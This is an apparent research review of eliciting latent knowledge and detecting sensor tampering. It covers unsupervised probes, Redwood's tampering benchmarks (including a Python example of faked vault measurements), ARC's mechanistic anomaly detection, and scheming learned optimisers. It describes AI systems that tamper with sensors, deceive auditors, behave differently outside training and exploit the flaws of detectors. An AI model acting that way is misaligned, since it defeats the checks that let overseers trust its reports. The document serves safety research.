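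When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels scored around 10 points higher. The simple unlabelled methods gained less, and some fell almost to chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large set of correct labels teaches a model new things, whereas the unlabelled methods only draw out what it already knows.

Some of the same researchers then built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). In one, a character in each maths problem agreed with one of the two solutions at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt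 was about their accuracy. The team did not test ICM, but it did test reusing the model's own answers, which takes less compute.

The methods were also overconfident. When the team mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. In a shorter account of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that one method came to mark every politically liberal answer as correct.

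In the test most similar to detecting tampering, the methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or more of the training examples were safe, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 on the larger of two models but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Combining easy labels with label-free methods helped only sometimes.

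### Rewarding a model's own confidence

Intuitor uses a model's confidence as the whole reward, whereas CCS and ICM use it as one part of a search for the truth. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from a common reinforcement-learning method in which a model writes several answers to a question and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward normally depends on whether an answer is correct. Intuitor replaces it with "self-certainty", which measures how sure the model is of each word it writes. Rewards of this kind measure how much the model concentrates its probability on a single continuation (*No Free Lunch*, 2025).

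Intuitor matched the usual method on mathematical benchmarks and generalized better to writing code, although it used no correct solutions. This is plausibly because the model was more often confident when its reasoning was right. Where the model's confidence doesn't match its correctness, rewarding confidence strengthens its mistakes.

*No Free Lunch* describes a related method that treats a model's most common answer as the correct label. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model makes 15 independent attempts. If each attempt is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 95% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 21% of the time. Training on the majority answer would therefore usually reinforce whichever answer the model already favored.

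Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. The 2025 version of *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* says that measuring certainty on the model as it trains helps guard against exploitation of the reward. Prasad and colleagues instead read their probes from a frozen copy of the model. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) asks whether rewarding average certainty keeps improving reasoning, and proposes comparing certainty at several levels across different answers to the same question.

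Rewarding a planner for certainty would not protect the diamond. The planner can predict with complete certainty that a faked camera feed will show a diamond, and that prediction would earn the same reward as an equally certain one about a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

### A belief or a coherent speaker

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an account of why methods like ICM work. It defines coherence as the probability that the model, as it was before further training, assigns to a set of answers taken together. The most coherent answers are those with the shortest description in terms of that model, so maximising coherence acts as a regulariser. This would favour the truth if truth were the simplest pattern for the model to describe. But a model trained on human writing may have a short description of "what people generally think", and if that is shorter than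 its description of the truth, the most coherent answers will be those a human simulator would give.

How the predictor uses a belief determines whether the belief is its own or that of a person it can imitate. If the predictor believes that the diamond is gone, that belief should affect its forecast of what a guard will find when opening the case, while a simulated viewer's belief should affect its forecast of what the viewer will say. Developers could test a candidate feature by changing it and seeing which forecasts change, without labels for whether the diamond was there. They would still have to know which forecasts ought to depend on the diamond, and a thorough enough deception might leave few that do.

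CCS, ICM and Intuitor do not include such a test. They check how answers fit together or how confident the model is, and a consistent, confident speaker can pass both checks and still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues leave open whether solving this problem is harder than getting accurate labels for things people don't know. But without any labels, developers may have no way to notice that they have found the wrong feature. Canavan and colleagues warn that if developers used such a method to look for AI systems that break the law in ways people can't see, it might fail unnoticed until the consequences were catastrophic.

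## Detecting sensor tampering from inconsistent measurements and unusual causes

Developers who only want to know whether someone has tampered with their sensors don't need to find everything a model believes. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, think this narrower task may also be easier. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), they give two reasons, which they call speculative and credit largely to ARC. Both reasons apply only when there are several measurements of the same outcome, or one detailed measurement such as a video.

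Tampering sometimes fails. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, one will show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. A failed attempt to protect the diamond usually leaves no such contradiction, because every sensor shows that the diamond is gone. Developers can therefore collect probable cases of tampering by looking for measurements that disagree. They can hope that the predictor's activations look similar when it forecasts failed tampering and successful tampering.

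The other reason is that agreement between measurements can have different causes. A diamond on its pedestal causes both the camera image and the reading of a pressure plate underneath. After successful tampering, the two agree because someone made them agree. Roger and colleagues imagine a robot called Rob that understands only how the predictor works in ordinary cases. Rob studies how the predictor arrived at the first measurement, then tries to guess the others. In an ordinary case, Rob finds the step that computes whether there is a diamond and guesses that the other sensors will show one too. In a tampered case, the first measurement comes from a computation that Rob doesn't recognise, so Rob has no basis for a guess.

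Either argument could fail. Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they go wrong. Disagreement between sensors also can't distinguish an AI that tampers from one that defends the sensors against somebody else's tampering, because failed tampering and failed defense could both leave the sensors in conflict. Rob's method assumes that the predictor computes once whether there is a diamond and uses the result for every sensor, and that it does this the same way in complicated cases as in simple ones.

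Even so, these are clues that most problems of hidden knowledge lack. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Redwood compares tampering detection with OpenAI's experiments on strong models trained by weak ones, and thinks it is more likely to work than weak-to-strong generalization in general.

### Real and fake positives

Each example in Redwood's benchmark has a text describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. The trusted set contains simple cases in which every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted set contains more varied and harder cases, and its measurements may be wrong. Developers can train a detector on all the texts and measurements, but not on the true answers for the untrusted set. They might have data like this if an AI first learned to imitate human actions, which the developers understand,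 and then learned by reinforcement to act in ways they don't understand.

When all the measurements are good, a case is a real positive if the outcome is also good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. The team scored each detector by its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. A detector that only predicted the sensor measurements, even perfectly, would score 0.5, because those measurements are the same in both groups.

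The score ignores cases with bad measurements because they matter less for training. If an AI gets a low reward for good code that fails its tests, it still has a reason to write correct code that passes, but if it gets a high reward for bad code that passes, it has a reason to write more bad code like that.

### Four datasets

The first dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a Diamond object. Code labelled "protector" and then code labelled "robber" act on it. The program ends by printing three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the vault's contents as text, which should include the word "Diamond". This simplified example is a fake positive:

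```
vault = Vault(items=[Diamond()])

# protector
vault.max_shine = lambda: 5
Vault.__repr__ = lambda self: "Diamond"
vault.insert(0, HardRock())

# robber
vault.pop()

# measurements
print(vault.max_shine())      # 5, as for a diamond
print(vault.max_hardness())   # 5, as for a diamond
print(vault)                  # "Diamond"
```

The protector's first two lines fix the shine reading and the printed text. The third puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list. The robber's command removes the last item, the diamond, and the rock supplies the hardness reading. If the protector had left out the rock, the vault would be empty and the hardness reading would reveal the theft, though the other two measurements would still look normal.

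The team wrote 29 easy templates for actions that do not lead to tampering and 76 hard ones. Trusted programs use only the easy templates, while untrusted programs use both. Each training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only bad measurements and 15% have measurements that disagree. The team made eight versions of the dataset, each omitting a random quarter of the hard templates.

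For each dataset, the team used the smallest language model that could predict the measurements reasonably well:

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness and printed contents | CodeGen 350M |
| Generated stories | Did an AI earn its target profit? | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Pythia 1.4B |
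| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | MPT 7B |
| Function correctness | Is a piece of code correct? | Whether it passes each of 5 to 10 tests | CodeGen 2B |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied the auditor's findings and the "true" answers. In one fake positive, the AI forges the bank's website and sends the auditor a deceptive email. The untrusted stories also include AIs that earn real profits through hacking or forgery, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing criminal behaviour. In other untrusted stories, outsiders try to make a success look like a failure.

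The text-properties task is the most contrived. It has a list of conditions, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 edits a text in a specified way for each condition the text meets. If the text meets the last condition, the edit adds emotions, predictions and a film reference. Earlier conditions can trigger similar edits, so all three can appear in the edited text even when the original did not meet the last condition.

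Function correctness is closest to a problem developers already have. One example is a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first. It passes tests with 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, but would fail with 1 + 2. The trusted set contains only functions of at most four lines. The predictor's prompt includes the tests, which makes the results easier to forecast but is unrealistic.

### Five ways to build a detector

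The team first fine-tuned each model to predict the measurements on both sets. The simplest detector is a probe on the fine-tuned model's activations, trained on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements are good. In the trusted set, good measurements and good outcomes always occur together, so the probe may learn to detect either one.

A method called probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to separate untrusted examples whose measurements conflict from trusted examples, whose measurements always agree. In the diamond dataset, the probe trains on about 3,000 untrusted programs and 5,000 trusted ones. Developers then apply the probe to untrusted examples with only good measurements, and suspect tampering in those that resemble the conflicting ones. They leave all untrusted examples with only good measurements out of training because some contain successful tampering.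 When the team included them under the label "consistent", the method stopped working.

"Dirtiness" probing uses only examples with good measurements and trains a probe to tell trusted ones from untrusted ones. All the fakes are in the untrusted set, but so are many real successes, so the labels don't distinguish the two. The method relies on fakes looking stranger than real successes, so that the probe is more confident they are untrusted. It could fail if an AI protected the diamond in a new way that looked even stranger than the fakes.

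Probing after concept erasure (PACE) tries to stop the probe from simply reading off the sensor forecast. Let **n** be the direction, with length 1, that leads from the average activations of untrusted examples with any bad measurement to the average for those with only good ones. The method replaces each example's activations **z** with

**z** − ⟨**z**, **n**⟩**n**,

where ⟨**z**, **n**⟩ is how far **z** extends along **n**. If **n** is (1, 0), for example, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A linear probe can then no longer tell from the activations whether all the measurements will be good. Developers train it on the trusted set as before, hoping that it will find the diamond instead.

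Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model, which has one output for each measurement and another that predicts whether all of them will be good. The individual outputs train on every example, but the combined output skips untrusted examples whose measurements are all good. Training therefore never rewards the combined output for answering "all good" when tampering succeeds. This is meant to make it depend on what the model represents about the diamond rather than on signs of tampering. The team doubts that this explains the method's results, because dropping those untrusted examples from all training worked about as well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the diamond dataset compared with 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning.

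For comparison, the team also trained models directly on the trusted set and tested whether the measurement predictor was more confident about real positives than fake ones. It trained detectors with the true answers for the untrusted set to estimate an upper bound on performance.

### What the detectors caught

On the diamond dataset, four methods beat these simple baselines. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing 0.91. The paper is inconsistent about how close the methods came to the ceiling: according to its results section, none came close, but according to its summary table and discussion, they almost matched it. A perfect score is 1, so the best method was at most 0.07 below the ceiling, though it still ranked about 7 in every 100 pairs in the wrong order.

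Developers need a threshold for rejecting scores, which even a high AUROC doesn't provide. The team fitted two bell curves to the scores, one for the suspected fakes and one for the rest, and used them to choose a threshold meant to let 5% of fakes through. Probing for evidence of tampering actually let 3.8% through, and dirtiness probing let 3.5% through. At 3.8%, about 76 of the 2,000 fakes in a training set would get through.

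The detectors did about as well on programs that used hard templates missing from their training, which suggests that they might catch some new forms of tampering. But they also did about as well when the team replaced Python's keywords and other common words with random letters, so the predictors seem to have relied mostly on patterns in the generated programs rather than prior knowledge of code. Roger and colleagues consider this their least realistic dataset.

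Results on the stories were weaker. Probing for evidence of tampering was again the best method, but it scored far below the nearly perfect ceiling. Dirtiness probing and PACE gave smaller gains over the baselines, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. The probe trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so it usually ranked fakes above real successes. The discussion section's claim of nearly matching the ceiling includes this dataset, but the detailed results and the summary table contradict it.

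Probing for evidence of tampering clearly beat the baselines on text properties but fell well short of the ceiling. No method beat the baselines on function correctness, where the predictor was weak, with an AUROC of only 0.77 for individual test results, and even detectors trained on the true answers did badly.

The arguments for detectability also don't fit that dataset well. An honest programmer's mistake can easily pass some tests and fail others, so conflicting results are poor evidence of tampering. The predictor might also forecast each test's result from only the lines of code that the test runs, without computing whether the whole function is correct. In that case, Rob would have no shared computation to look for. The methods did best on the diamond programs and the stories, the two datasets in which conflicting measurements are strong evidence of tampering. This fits the first argument,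 although the datasets also differ in size, predictor and difficulty.

In all four datasets, the researchers wrote or generated the tampering in advance, and no AI was trying to get past the detector. Training would give a policy an incentive to avoid conflicting measurements, so it might produce few of the botched tampering attempts that the best method learns from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering. Developers could also train a version of the policy with weaker penalties for conflicting measurements and let it tamper somewhere safe.

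### Asking whether the usual explanation applies

Rob's reasoning resembles a research approach that Christiano set out in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Developers would collect cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and find an explanation of how the predictor forecasts that appearance. For a new plan, they would ask whether the diamond appears safe for the same reason.

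The explanation has to describe the predictor's computation. Saying that the predictor forecasts a diamond because training made its forecasts match reality doesn't help detect tampering, since this is equally true when the camera is showing a fake. A useful explanation would start from the network's weights and the kind of inputs it receives. It would show why millions of pixels form a diamond, why several cameras show consistent views of it, and why the image stays the same from one moment to the next.

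Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but here it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made a replica that reflects light in the same way. Christiano argues that even a replica with every atom in the right place would count as an anomaly. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances don't change it, but here someone designed a huge disturbance to end in the same structure.

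Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, even if they look normal. The same test might catch a scheming model if its honest answers in training and its later strategic answers came from different mechanisms.

A real predictor would forecast safe-looking diamonds for many reasons, and developers wouldn't know which ones were bad. Christiano proposes choosing a small ε that is larger than the share of training cases that could involve tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking diamonds in training might be the complete set of good reasons. Developers would reject a new plan if any such set failed to explain why the diamond appears safe.

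Suppose that ε is 0.2% and that in 90% of training cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.9% because a guard stops a thief, and in 0.1% because of tampering. The first two reasons account for 99.9% of cases, enough to be the complete set of good reasons. They don't explain why the diamond appears safe under a plan that depends on tampering, so developers reject that plan. Without the guard, the other two reasons account for only 90.1% of cases, so every acceptable set includes the guard, and a plan that relies on a guard passes.

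If the guard had stopped a thief in only 0.1% of the training cases, a set without the guard would account for 99.9% and would be acceptable, so developers would also reject plans that relied on the guard. The method can therefore treat a rare or novel defence as tampering. This is a serious drawback if developers are using a capable AI to find defences that people haven't thought of.

### Tracing two sensors to a common cause

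Christiano's suggested remedy uses a camera and a pressure plate. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or a clever defence stops the thief, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason: the diamond is still in place. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings have no such cause in common.

The revised test looks for an explanation that accounts for each sensor reading separately but explains as little as possible of their agreement. For the clever defence, the explanation has to include the step from the defence to the safe diamond to account for either reading. It also has to include the link from the safe diamond to the agreement between the sensors, because that link explains most of the training cases. Together these explain the agreement, so the plan passes. For the robber, an explanation can include the effect of tampering on each sensor but leave out the link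 between tampering and the sensors' agreement, so developers reject the plan. Whether this works depends on exactly how one defines an explanation and its parts, and ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it could settle that.

Christiano also proposed small tests of the general approach, including one in the Game of Life with two sensors 50 cells apart along both axes. A glider, the five-cell pattern that travels diagonally, takes 200 steps to travel between them. In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. The detector would have to recognise a case in which two separate gliders produce the same timing. Christiano expected that training a reporter on labelled examples would already solve puzzles like this, but thought a solution based on explanations would be more likely to extend to harder cases.

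Another proposed test uses backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave abnormally. The detector receives the model and an input containing the trigger, and must recognise that the model is handling the input abnormally. Researchers can easily build such models and check the detector's answers.

### Later tests and ARC's change of course

Later experiments have used much simpler substitutes for an explanation. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* worked very well on some of the tasks with planted errors, but none worked well on all of them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how far the model's handling of two inputs depends on the same parameters. The defender compares a new input with a trusted set and treats it as an anomaly if the model seems to handle it using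 mechanisms that it doesn't use for the trusted examples. The defender doesn't need to know what those mechanisms do, whereas ARC wanted an explanation of the behaviour itself.

ARC's original forecasts covered the whole problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In 2021 it estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and about a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

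By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center had moved almost entirely to studying explanations, but it still had no adequate definition of what counts as an explanation. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. He remained optimistic, partly because in the cases where his methods for finding explanations failed, it also looked as if training could not produce an honest reporter even with correct labels.

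In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. Sampling means running a network on many random inputs and looking at the results, which is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, a test of 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing the problem. ARC wants to estimate failure rates from the network's weights, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

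So far the results concern much simpler networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of a basic type of neural network with random, untrained weights. The method never runs the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The next step would be to follow a network through training, which he expects to be much harder.

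Mechanistic anomaly detection has become a secondary aim for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Mike Winer, speaking only for himself, calls it an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although many of his colleagues still think it is possible.

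Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The earlier 50% was for a different question, whether a solution exists at all. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding those explanations is practical. He still expects that explanations would help developers base training on what causes a good-looking result, but ARC has done little recent work on this because it expects finding the explanations to be the main obstacle. If the programme fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

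## When the answer is missing from the model that is read

Even a perfect direct translator can report only what the predictor represents. The main reason to expect the predictor to represent a hidden theft is that it needs this fact to forecast the footage. That reason does not apply to facts that don't affect anything the predictor has to forecast, and under some plans the diamond's location could be such a fact.

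### What it takes for a model to know something

Christiano and colleagues ask only for a guarantee that the reporter will never give an answer when the model unambiguously "knows" that another is better. A false answer about something the model has no information on does not break this guarantee.

A counterexample to a training strategy must therefore make a strong case that the model knew the right answer. The question should be plainly about the outside world, and the right and wrong answers should be very different. The fact should have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model should understand how people talk about the fact well enough to answer correctly whenever people can judge. Some feature of its computation should vary with the fact and explain its accurate forecasts, and that feature must be at work in the case at hand. If the diamond is gone, for instance,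 the model's forecast should fit what happens much better than it would have if the diamond were still there.

Christiano and colleagues do not treat these as necessary conditions for knowledge, and they do not know how to check them in an arbitrary model. They rely on human judgment to decide whether a model knows something, and they don't expect a formal definition of knowledge until someone solves the problem. In 2021 they could work without one because every strategy they knew of failed in cases where it was clear whether the model knew the answer.

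Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer a philosophical account of when an internal state of a language model counts as a belief. They propose four conditions, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, the state mostly marks true sentences as true.
- **Coherence:** the state stays consistent when someone rephrases a sentence, negates it or joins it to another.
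- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state in working out what to write.

No single condition is enough. Other researchers had trained probes that recognised true sentences with high accuracy, but on data without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The failures of Contrast-Consistent Search showed that coherence alone is not enough either.

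Researchers can again test for use by altering the state and seeing what changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that belief. The test is harder to apply in general, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goal, and true beliefs are useful for deceiving people as well as informing them.

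Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because they think its behaviour offers too little evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take the view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. They point out that such a system might have no easily accessible representation of what it believes. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program knows that one move is better than another, but that knowledge lies in the whole search and no single variable records it, so a reporter that looked for a stored answer would not find one.

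Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether beliefs in this behavioural sense predict what models do. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions or bets about the same unknown fact. The researchers then assumed that a single number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they supposed that

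log-odds of "yes" = α_*j* + β_*j* × log(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where β_*j* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) similarly found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions. These results support talking about what a capable model believes, but Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief must correspond to a particular kind of internal state.

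They also had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The models were evidently still forming their beliefs as they reasoned, so the activations might not have contained a settled answer for a reporter to read beforehand.

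### A predictor that stops tracking the diamond

A model could also have had the answer and discarded it. *Is ELK enough?*, a 2022 post by Adam Shimi based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers plans that begin by tampering with every sensor and never undo the tampering. The sensors then receive exactly the data they would have recorded if the vault had done nothing. Shimi calls this "going into the matrix". A thief may or may not take the diamond afterwards.

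An ordinary predictor would now need to track two diamonds, the real one and the one in the fake data. But only the fake one affects the footage, and it behaves just as the real one would have if nobody had touched it. A "lazy" predictor could therefore stop tracking the real diamond, use the same variable for the fake one, and still predict the footage perfectly. If someone asked whether the diamond was in the vault, a direct translator would read the predictor's only diamond variable and answer "yes", even if a thief had taken the real one.

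The more permanent the tampering is, the less training discourages this. Suppose the fake feed has a 1% chance of failing during the period the predictor must forecast, and that the diamond is then equally likely to be there or gone. If the feed fails, a predictor that has tracked the diamond can predict what the camera will show, while one that hasn't can do no better than chance, which adds one bit of loss. Tracking therefore reduces the loss by an average of 0.01 bits per forecast. If the feed can never fail, tracking doesn't reduce the loss but still takes computation.

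Shimi claims only that lazy predictors are possible and somewhat more efficient, not that they are likely, but possibility is enough to matter under ARC's worst-case standard. The case still doesn't violate ARC's guarantee, because once the diamond's location has no effect on the forecast, the location fails one of the tests for knowledge, and the model cannot know that "yes" is wrong. A more careful translator might detect that the variable now stands for something else and answer "unknown", but it still could not report where the diamond was.

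The predictor can stop modelling the room only if it has inferred that the sensors will never again show the real room. The reporter should therefore truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether the sensors have been tampered with. Christiano and colleagues include a similar question in their scoring, so their version of the SmartVault could reject the plan without determining what happened to the diamond.

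### A successor that the predictor cannot foresee

Shimi's other case is meant to avoid that question. In it, the plan is to build a new AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what this successor will do, but it can predict that the footage will look as if nothing had happened. Similarly, someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his next move but can predict that they will lose.

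A lazy predictor might stop modelling the vault as soon as the successor exists. It would keep using its old diamond variable to forecast the footage and might never compute whether the successor tampers with the sensors. A truthful reporter might then have no information about tampering to report, or might answer from a model of the room in which everything still looks normal. Exposing the problem would now require a question like "Does the plan build an AI that could tamper with the sensors?"

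That question also doesn't reliably separate good plans from bad ones. A successor that could tamper with the sensors might protect the diamond instead, and the predictor may be unable to predict which it will do. Rejecting every plan involving such a successor would be safe in this respect, but it would also rule out good plans that use capable new AI systems.

Shimi is more worried by the pattern. The owner began with a simple question about a physical object, then needed a question about the sensors, and then one about what the plan might build. Each time, some question would have revealed the problem, so the cases don't show that elicitation is impossible. But to trust the answer about the diamond in the worst case, the owner might need to know all of these questions in advance, and can't tell from two added questions how many more there are.

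We could end the list by asking, as in mechanistic anomaly detection, whether the diamond appears on camera for the ordinary reason. This question covers fake feeds and unpredictable successors without naming either. But a lazy predictor may contain no answer to it either, so the reporter would have to treat a missing explanation as a "no". Training on simple cases, where the ordinary explanation is either clearly present or clearly absent, might not teach it to do that.

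### Giving the reporter access to the planner

A commenter on *Is ELK enough?* questioned how these cases could lead to disaster. The commenter argued that if an AI doesn't know the diamond is gone, it can't use that knowledge to carry out a betrayal. The commenter also asked why the first AI, whose knowledge developers could elicit, would not apply safety techniques when building the successor.

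Shimi replied that the cases assume a separate planner and predictor. The planner might prepare a betrayal that the predictor could have worked out but did not, because its forecasts did not depend on the betrayal. The commenter pictured one large network that does most of the computation, with three small heads branching off it. One head forecasts the sensor readings, another chooses actions and the third is the reporter. Almost all of the planner's knowledge should then be in the shared layers, where the reporter can read it. To be more certain, developers could also feed the planner's own activations, weights and outputs to the reporter.

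The commenter called a separate learned planner "so obviously doomed" in the worst case, because the reasons for a series of actions are represented in the planner, while the predictor receives only the actions. The commenter compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text alone. Without access to the planner, the predictor and reporter might have to search through all the reasoning that could have produced the actions. Access to the planner's activations would narrow that search.

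Shimi accepted the point and reinterpreted the post as showing how hard elicitation is without access to the planner. He added that ARC's report did not state the need for such access. That is true of its main setup, although Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that they would want to elicit knowledge from any learned model that helps choose plans.

Access to the planner helps only when the planner has information that the predictor lacks. The simplest planner in ARC's report tries every series of actions and picks the one with the best score. If a plan that goes into the matrix scores best, this planner will choose it without representing what happens to the diamond. The reader's argument that an ignorant AI can't betray anyone still holds, but the owner loses the diamond anyway. How strongly the search favours plans that the predictor misunderstands depends on how hard the planner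 optimises the reporter's answers.

### When the model has goals of its own

In a scheming model, some part of the system does contain the answer, but that part may be a learned optimiser, a process inside the trained network that itself searches for plans or learns new models. This process would have arisen during training without being explicitly built, and it might take the reporter into account when choosing its actions.

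Christiano and colleagues first consider a harmless case, in which a predictor works out what objects are in a room and then quickly trains a small model to simulate how they interact. That inner model has latent knowledge, and the way it represents that knowledge may differ from one forecast to the next. A reporter that always read the activations in the same way would miss this knowledge, so the reporter would have to train a second, inner reporter for each forecast. But if the labels reward only answers that people accept, the easiest solution may be an inner reporter that is itself a human simulator, giving the answers people would give.

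In another example, the predictor uses an inner model to plan its own calculations, as a person might with pen and paper, and picks the steps it predicts will give the lowest loss. A capable predictor like this could probably tell whether a situation might have come from its training data. If it had answered questions truthfully only because that kept its loss low, it might stop doing so in situations that could never have appeared in training. This would be close to scheming, even though the predictor's only goal is the low loss that training rewarded.

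ARC tentatively proposes applying the method recursively. During training, an outer system would learn to locate the inner model and show it to people, who would then examine it with whatever elicitation method had worked for the predictor. The final reporter would learn to do the same. In a variant, the AI would supply a "certificate" with each answer, meaning evidence that the answer came from a procedure that favours honesty. If penalising computation turned out to favour honest reporters, for example, the certificate might show that the answer came from the fastest function that also answered the training questions well. Some elicitation methods might also work unchanged on inner models, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would for a system that recognises its training data.

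The other proposal is to learn what the agent knows instead of training a network that might contain the agent itself. It relies on imitative generalisation, which searches for changes to people's beliefs that would help them forecast better. Developers would search for the agent's model of the world in a form that people with AI assistants could use. These people would then do the forecasting and planning themselves, and developers would train a faster system to imitate them. If the search worked as intended, the model it found would contain no agent that could plan around the reporter.

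The hope is that a model of the world is simpler than an agent that contains the same model. Suppose the model takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, and the agent's goals and methods of planning take another 10,000. A search that favours short descriptions saves 10,000 bits by leaving the agent out. But if people's less skilful use of the model added more than 10,000 bits to the total loss on the training data, the search would favour including the agent. The proposal therefore works only if people and their assistants can use the knowledge almost as well as the agent could.

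Nobody has shown that they could. The recursive answer also has a more basic gap, because it needs a method that already works on a predictor without a learned optimiser. This is why Christiano and colleagues chose to work on that case first. They wrote that they had "very little idea" how hard the problem would be with learned optimisers. It might be straightforward once the simpler case was solved, or it might contain most of the difficulty.

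The recursion may also branch. An inner model could run an algorithm that builds up knowledge of its own, which would leave two places to read. A system more capable than its developers might also design a new kind of AI that works nothing like a neural network. ARC did not try to solve that case in advance and hoped that an aligned AI would try to solve it. Researchers also disagree about whether scheming must leave a detectable internal trace. Smith and colleagues treat whether deception has a consistent internal mechanism as an open empirical question.

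## What happens when the report is optimised

Suppose the predictor does represent hidden thefts, and the reporter reads that representation correctly for 99 plans in 100. That accuracy is excellent for answering questions about plans that people propose, but the reporter may still be a poor basis for a reward, because a planner that searches widely is likely to find a plan that the reporter misreports.

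### How selection finds the mistakes

Say that 1% of candidate plans are bad but receive a perfect score of 1, while good plans receive honest scores of about 0.9. If the planner considers *n* plans, the probability that it finds and chooses a bad one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is about 63% for 100 plans and 99.996% for 1,000.

This happens because the mistakes outscore the good plans. If half of the good plans also scored 1, and the planner chose at random among the top scorers, it would pick a bad plan at most about 2% of the time, however many plans it considered. A planner that accepts any plan above a modest threshold is much safer than one that always picks the highest-scoring one, but it gives up the outstanding plans that justify using a capable planner.

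Small errors spread over all plans do less harm than rare, large ones. Suppose each plan's score is its true worth plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winner's lead over the average plan is then error. But the winner among 100 plans is truly about 1.8 standard deviations better than the average plan, and the winner among 1,000 is about 2.3 better, so searching harder still helps. Searching harder becomes harmful when errors are rare and large, as a human simulator's are.

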